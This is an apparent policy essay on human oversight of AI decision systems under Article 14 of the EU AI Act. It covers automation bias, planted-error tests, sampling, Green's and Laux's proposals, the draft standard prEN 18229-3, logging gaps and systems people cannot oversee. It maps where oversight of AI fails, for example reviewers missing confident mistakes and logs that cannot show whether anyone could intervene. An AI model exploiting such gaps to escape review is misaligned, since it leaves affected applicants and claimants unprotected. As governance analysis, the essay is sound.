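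Planting errors also lets an employer estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from the override rate. If the retailer plants four wrong results a day among a reviewer's files, it has 80 after 20 working days. If the reviewer catches 60, their detection rate is about 75%, give or take ten percentage points. At six minutes each, the planted files take 24 minutes a day. The retailer must use invented applicants, or remove the planted errors before they affect anyone, and it can plant only faults it has thought of. It can easily hide a certificate from the program, but would find it much harder to invent a subtly unfair judgement of someone's leadership potential.

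The checklist also recommends testing people's decisions without the system from time to time. The drop in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors is a reason to do so, but it doesn't show that occasional practice without the software would have prevented the decline. Such practice can harm people if the AI-supported service is better, since a doctor might miss a growth that the software would have found. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem. A radiologist can use last year's scans, but the retailer has no known outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

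### Freedom to disagree

The Polish job-centre clerks had good reason to fear overruling their system. According to the EDPS report, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The checklist therefore recommends a formal right to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. Such a right is easy to write down, but staff will probably judge it by what happened to the last person who used it. Nobody seems to have tested how much difference it makes.

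Sterz and colleagues point out that having to file a report for every override may also discourage overseers from challenging a doubtful result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Overseers could then no longer avoid paperwork by agreeing, but they would have to write something for every case. If a sentence takes 30 seconds, 10,000 reasons a week take another 83 hours, and many may soon become stock phrases such as "score looks correct".

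Performance targets can do more damage than either. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. The staff may have meant well, and ethics training would hardly have helped while the targets stayed the same. The EDPS report, however, treats the lack of review as a failure of intentions.

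The checklist's suggested performance indicators, the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, need care for the same reason. The detection rate is a good measure if the organisation knows which cases are wrong, for instance because it planted them. A target for overrides would only encourage people to change correct results.

Employers can also make the job more satisfying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, links the four conditions to a meaningful role, a chance to gain mastery, autonomy and a stimulating task. According to the paper, good job design can't stop someone with bad intentions, but it can make good intentions more likely.

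### Green's case against relying on overseers

All these measures depend on people being able to supervise algorithms under the right conditions. Ben Green disputes that they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and shielding agencies and software vendors from blame.

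Green doubts that training or better explanations will solve the problem, since neither has helped reliably. It is also odd that an agency often buys an algorithm because it thinks its staff make too many mistakes, then relies on the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Green later said, when discussing Google's bans on Gmail accounts, that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

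Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, the Polish employment ministry would have had to test beforehand whether clerks could recognise a wrong profile in the time available. If the clerks had corrected almost nothing in the test, the ministry could not have cited their final say as a safeguard.

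The EDPS has moved some way towards this position. Its report recommends public evaluation and approval to complement human oversight, and says organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. The checklist adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't go into use until its owner has fixed it.

Green convincingly criticizes laws that merely require a person to be present, but the proposed remedy has limits. It concerns government, and a retailer has no voters to approve its CV program. A majority may also approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly. A trial can measure how many missing certificates recruiters notice, but it can't measure whether they correct unfair rankings until somebody decides what a fair ranking is.

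### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from the same weaknesses but tries to design around them. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review decisions because officials may be mistaken or self-interested, and these precautions give citizens better grounds for trust. Laux applies this idea, "institutionalised distrust", to the people who oversee AI. The EDPS report summarises the proposal in six principles, which a benefits office could apply as follows:

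- Justification: the office publishes a report on why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- Periodic mandates: it changes its auditors every few years, so that they don't grow too close to the office or the provider.
- Collective decisions: several people share the oversight, so that no single person's bias decides a case.
- Limited competence: no one body chooses the system, supervises it and hears the complaints.
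- Justiciability and accountability: claimants can challenge a decision in court.
- Transparency: the office discloses how its oversight works, whether the overseers themselves use AI, and how they performed in tests.

These principles do more to guard against bad incentives than against lack of skill. Rotation may reduce skill, because a new auditor needs time to learn where the system fails. Collective decisions help only if the members differ. The EDPS report warns that institutionalised distrust may not work if the organisation's own norms are biased. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study, for example, put their employer's interests first, so three of them on a panel might agree with one another. An outsider, such as a claimants' representative, would be a better third member than another employee.

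### In defence of reading individual files

Defenders of individual review can point to cases where overseers did catch errors. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm estimates the risk to each child. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Unlike the recruiter who sees only a score, they had other information about the family and the freedom to use it.

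The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports weaker automation bias among experts, so Green's pessimism may also be less justified for experienced caseworkers than for the laypeople in many experiments.

Another defence is that a human can take an individual's circumstances into account, and this doesn't depend on accuracy rates. Reuben Binns, who studies algorithms and law, uses the term "individual justice" for assessing people on their own merits. The parents on leave who applied for a mortgage had a good explanation for their low income, but an average for similar borrowers would not have revealed it.

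Individual review can also come in time to help the applicant, which an audit rarely does.

These arguments show that individual review is worthwhile when reviewers have independent information and enough time to use it. Green's proposal would allow such review, since an agency could present the Allegheny results as evidence. The defenders haven't shown that a reviewer with only a score and 30 seconds provides individual justice.

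### Which check catches which fault?

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Each layer needs different information, so an organisation can't make up for a missing layer by doing more of another.

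| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | A misread certificate; unusual personal circumstances | Small biases that appear only across many cases |
| Review of uncertain cases | Borderline results | Confident mistakes |
| Random sampling | Common errors; careless approval by reviewers | Rare errors; most individual injustices |
| Audit | Unsuitable criteria, poor training, a confusing display | Faults that begin after the audit |
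| Monitoring of group outcomes | Unequal selection rates; sudden changes after an update | Individual errors; the cause of a gap |
| Complaints | Mistakes that the affected person can recognise | Harm to people who don't know about it or don't complain |

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. For 10,000 decisions, that means checking 1,000 files, which takes 100 hours at six minutes each. If a fault affects 50 decisions, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it affects ten, the chance is about 65%. But each applicant's file has a 90% chance of not being checked, and the check usually comes after the decision has taken effect.

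The EDPS report therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and covering different groups. The checklist adds that the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. This matters in hiring, where complaints may reveal mistaken rejections but not undeserved interviews. The organisation also needs some random files, because a sample of only suspicious cases can't show how often the system is wrong when its output seems certain.

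The organisation with 10,000 decisions could use about five reviewers to check all 1,000 uncertain cases and a random 500 of the 9,000 confident ones. At six minutes a case, this would take 150 hours a week and leave some time for practice and planted errors. An analyst could compare group outcomes across all 10,000 decisions. At a 2% error rate, the random sample would contain about ten of the 180 confident mistakes, enough to show a problem. The people affected by the other 170 would still have to complain, or rely on the organisation to go back and find them once it knew what had gone wrong.

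## How is effective oversight proved, and what if it cannot be achieved?

Suppose the supervisory authority asks the software company to show that recruiters can effectively oversee its CV program. The company could point to a manual, a training course and a stop button, or to a test in which recruiters caught three-quarters of the program's mistakes. The evidence it needs depends on what "effectively" means in Article 14(1) of the AI Act, which doesn't define the word.

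### Result or effort?

French lawyers distinguish obligations of result, such as a carrier's duty to deliver a parcel, from obligations of means, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient competently without promising a cure. If Article 14 imposed an obligation of result, every wrongful rejection that a recruiter failed to catch would count against the provider. Under an obligation of means, a manual, a training course and a stop button might be enough.

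Much of the wording suggests a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Under Article 14(2), oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, which does not require it to succeed, and "minimise" allows for some remaining risk. Article 14(4) requires that overseers be "enabled" to do five things, not that they do them, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The biometrics rule in Article 14(5) shows that the legislators could prescribe a result when they wanted one, because it requires measures to "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match.

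The main argument that a manual and a button are not enough is that Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, not just that they can oversee it. The five abilities in Article 14(4) also serve "the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, so they are a means to effective oversight and not a substitute for it.

Scholars mostly lean towards judging oversight by its results, though without requiring a guarantee. Sterz and colleagues call oversight effective only if the overseer can reliably reduce risk. Laux and Ruschemeier think that a measure against automation bias must actually raise awareness, and Baum and Laux argue that the mere presence of a person is not enough. Griesel and Matschak, by contrast, stress how much leeway the Act's qualifiers leave. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI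 Regulation?*, consider it an open problem to define when oversight is effective.

The most convincing reading of Article 14(1) falls between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort. It requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and their performance over many attempts shows whether they can. One missed certificate proves little, but if forty trained recruiters miss most of the program's mistakes under normal working conditions, the program fails the requirement, however good its manual is.

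The CJEU took a similar approach to data security in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after a cyberattack exposed data on more than six million people held by Bulgaria's tax agency. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security. The Court held that the attack alone didn't prove the agency had failed to meet this standard. It also held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that national courts had to examine the measures in substance. If courts treat oversight the same way, they won't accept harm alone as proof of a breach of Article 14 or paperwork alone as proof of compliance.

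### The draft standard

Many providers will try to avoid this argument by following a harmonised standard. Once the standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply, which shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission explains. If the software company follows such a standard, the authority has to show that recruiters can't oversee the program, rather than the company having to convince the authority that they can. To show this, the authority may need the experiment that the company never ran.

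No harmonised standard on oversight exists yet. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Official Journal now cites the first of these standards, on quality management. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so it doesn't help a provider show that it complies with Article 14, on human oversight.

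The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The full text costs about €105, but DIN publishes the contents list for free. The left column of the table groups some of the draft's headings, and the right column shows where each topic would come up in the CV program, not what the draft requires.

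| Topic in the contents list | Where it would come up |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | The time between a rejection and the email |
| Overload and conflict | More alerts than a recruiter can handle |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Hardly at all, since emails can wait |
| Retrospective review | A monthly check of rejected CVs |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A warning that scores shifted after an update |
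| Continuous monitoring | Someone watching the program as it runs |
| Limitations on residual risk | Risk left to measures the retailer carries out |
| Awareness of, and testing for, automation bias | Recruiters who approve wrong rankings |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe-state transition | Reordering the list; halting an overnight run |

The heading on testing for automation bias is the most promising, because Article 14 mentions only awareness. It doesn't make clear whether providers must measure how often people accept wrong outputs or may just hand out a questionnaire. A detailed test protocol seems unlikely, because the clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, while those on biometric identification span three.

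The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British standards body BSI (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*). It will therefore help the software company more than the retailer. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, reached the draft stage in November 2025 (DIN's *Information technology* (2025)), but following it would not alone create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

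After the enquiry, a European standard normally goes to a formal vote. To make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional procedure that lets AI drafts skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they will address comments on those drafts in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-3, a flaw reported in September 2026 could remain in the first edition. The European Commission must still review the published standard before citing it. A member state or the European Parliament can later object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

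### Who decides how much is enough?

An experiment can show that recruiters catch 70% of a program's errors, but not whether 70% is enough. That depends on a decision about how much risk applicants should bear. The committee that writes the standard will make this decision if it sets a threshold; otherwise, each provider will make it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of that committee, JTC 21. It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The group then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not ensured an open and balanced process. The committee doesn't publish its membership or its minutes.

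Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The European Commission replied that the standards bodies are responsible for technical content, but that its officials attend the meetings and about a dozen of them had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Anjinho wrote in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained, above all transparency.

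The European Ombudsman found no maladministration on the complaint and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed the importance of transparency. In November 2026 Anjinho called for more transparency, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. On 6 October the Commission had already proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which would increase transparency and make some standards free to read, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to consider it, so it will probably come too late for the first edition of prEN 18229-3.

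### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is quick, but it shows only that a course took place, not that anyone learned from it. The other way is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

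Langer and colleagues warn that experiments take a lot of resources and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment after updates or staff changes.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 40 recruiters each review 50 invented applications, five of which the program has wrongly rejected. They see 200 errors in total and catch 150, or 75%. These 200 observations aren't fully independent, because a careless recruiter will miss several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by

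1 + (errors per recruiter − 1) × correlation between one recruiter's results

With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the 200 errors carry as much information as about 111 independent ones, and the margin of error is about eight percentage points. At two minutes per application, the review takes 67 hours and costs €2,000 at €30 an hour.

Comparing two versions of the screen takes more people. The company would need about 54 recruiters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%.

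Errors are also unrealistically common in this test, which matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the real program wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, each recruiter must review 250 applications to encounter five errors, which takes more than eight hours. The reviewing then costs about €10,000, plus the researchers' time. A company could afford this once for a program that sorts hundreds of thousands of applicants, but a small firm that updates its model every month could hardly afford to repeat the test after each update.

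The company must also count the correct decisions that recruiters wrongly reverse. In the larger test, the 40 recruiters review 10,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly rejected. If they catch 150 of those errors but wrongly reverse 1% of the other 9,800 decisions, they add 98 new errors, and the total falls only from 200 to 148, a 26% reduction. A company that advertised the 75% detection rate would make its oversight look almost three times as effective as it was.

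These calculations depend on knowing which decisions are wrong. That is easy with a planted mistake, such as a missing certificate, but harder when the question is whether a decision was fair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which a system can't satisfy all at once, so there may be no correct answer to score against. A panel of experienced recruiters could supply a reference answer, but may share the bias the test is meant to find.

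Matched applications partly solve this problem. Researchers can give half of the recruiters a CV with a woman's name and the other half the same CV with a man's, then compare how often each group corrects the program's low score. Different correction rates would reveal unequal treatment without anyone having to decide who deserved the interview. The method can't show whether a penalty for career breaks is justified.

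Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that its choice was the best available.

The Act already gives providers a reason to test whether human oversight works in practice. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. It doesn't mention experiments with overseers, but a company that tested its model on 100,000 CVs and never watched a recruiter use the program would struggle to show that it had tested for compliance with Article 14 at all. Outside scrutiny may come late, because the provider of hiring software carries out the conformity assessment itself.

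An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for the assessment to include randomised controlled trials of oversight. It cited its author's own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The final Act doesn't require such trials.

### What the Spanish guide asks for

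Until the standard arrives, one of the more detailed official guides is from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). It isn't binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the AI Omnibus. Its two worked examples are a smart insulin pump and a program that proposes welfare payments.

Its most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode, which deliberately makes the system produce wrong outputs. The welfare program might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. It should work only in a test environment.

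The guide also lists 32 documents that can help demonstrate compliance, of which 20 are for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. The entry on forced errors is a manual describing the function, and no entry is a record of how well people did when they used it. A company could therefore assemble all 32 documents and still have no evidence that its overseers catch errors.

AESIA usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the volume is high, because a wrong decision may be hard to undo. This goes further than Article 14 requires, but it is sensible for insulin doses. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a week would need about 29 reviewers at six minutes per decision, so the advice is good only if the office can employ that many.

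### Why logs aren't enough

The Spanish guide recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the person decided. The retailer can use these records to calculate how often recruiters override the system, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they catch errors.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* identifies a more basic gap, which is that an ordinary log does not show whether a person could have stopped a particular decision. If a program rejects an applicant at 02:14 and sends the email at 02:15, the log records both events. The authority also needs to know whether somebody had the power to stop the email at that moment and enough time to do so. If the recruiter with that power started work at 08:30, nobody could have intervened, even though the program had a working override button.

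Making the log tamper-proof doesn't help, because that only guarantees that nobody has altered an incomplete record. The log has to include who was on duty, what they were allowed to do and how long the program waited before it acted. The paper plans to test its argument by giving three panels of experts increasingly detailed records and comparing how many such questions they answer correctly, but it reports no results yet. It also excludes questions of fairness, which concern patterns across many decisions rather than particular events.

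Even a complete log shows only that the recruiter had an opportunity to intervene. It can show that a file stayed open for six minutes, but not whether the recruiter was reading it. For the same reason, logs rarely prove automation bias in a single case. An experiment measures how people use the opportunity to intervene, but only under test conditions. A provider therefore needs experiments to show that recruiters can catch errors, and logs to show that working conditions resemble those in the experiment. If recruiters had two minutes per file in the test but have 20 seconds at the retailer, the test result is weak evidence of how well they catch errors there. The EDPS checklist recommends measuring operators' average reaction time, which would help with this comparison, and reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

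### What if nobody can oversee the system?

Tests might show that trained recruiters catch almost none of the mistakes made by an agent that interviews and rejects applicants by itself. The Act has no article on systems that people cannot oversee, so such a case falls under its general rules.

On the strictest reading, the provider may not sell an agent that cannot be effectively overseen. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements, including Article 14, and it does not exempt systems for which this is difficult. If the agent is already on the market, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The supervisory authority can order similar steps under Article 79, in addition to any fine.

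Taken literally, this answer would also ban some systems that make people safer. One is the grid software that acts too fast for a human to veto. Another is a diagnostic program that errs once in 1,000 cases. A doctor who reviews its results could easily reverse more right answers than wrong ones. Banning either system could increase the risks that Article 14(2) is meant to minimise.

Another answer is that other safeguards can compensate for limited human oversight. AESIA's guide says that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance must be. The draft standard has a heading on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, so its drafters also seem to expect them, but the heading doesn't show what they would require instead.

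One form of human oversight may replace another, as when engineers set the grid software's limits in advance and review each disconnection afterwards. But a provider can't offer better accuracy in place of oversight, because it must meet all of the Act's requirements, including oversight by natural persons under Article 14. Later review lets a retailer invite a wrongly rejected applicant if the job is still open, but it is a poor substitute where the harm can't be repaired, as when a hospital gives a fatal dose.

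The remaining possibility, that the Act requires less oversight when oversight is harder, does not fit Article 14(3). Supporters of this reading can cite the words "commensurate" and "proportionate", but the article ties oversight measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, not to difficulty. It requires stronger measures as autonomy grows, even though more autonomous agents are usually harder to oversee. Proportionality can therefore justify lighter oversight of a program that does little harm, or dropping the veto for the grid software, but not lighter oversight of a dangerous program because it is opaque.

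The most important question is whether the task or the provider's design makes oversight impossible. The grid software can't be overseen because of its task, but the recruitment agent rejects people without review only because its provider built it that way. The provider can make it hold rejections until a recruiter has read the interview, or limit it to scheduling. If the provider does neither, Article 14 should keep the agent off the market for that use.

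If a system needs frequent human intervention, the EDPS would keep it out of use until its owner has fixed it. This principle is sound for systems meant to make decisions. If a CV program misplaces 120 of 600 applicants, for example, its owner should improve the program rather than rely on a more alert recruiter to catch the errors.

The principle fits less well where a system only selects cases for people to examine. Reviewers reject about four in five of the matches that airline-passenger software produces, and the law expects them to, because the software is meant to narrow the search. A low need for intervention also doesn't show that people can oversee a system. The diagnostic program that errs once in 1,000 cases would easily pass the EDPS test, although its rare errors are the hardest to catch.

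Oversight can also be possible in principle but beyond the deployer's resources. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support and doesn't qualify that duty with the word "proportionate", so a retailer can't excuse inadequate oversight by saying that its only recruiter has just one free afternoon. The retailer can use the program for vacancies that attract about 80 applicants, because the recruiter can read their CVs in under three hours. For a vacancy with 600 applicants, it has to find more reviewers or stop using the program.
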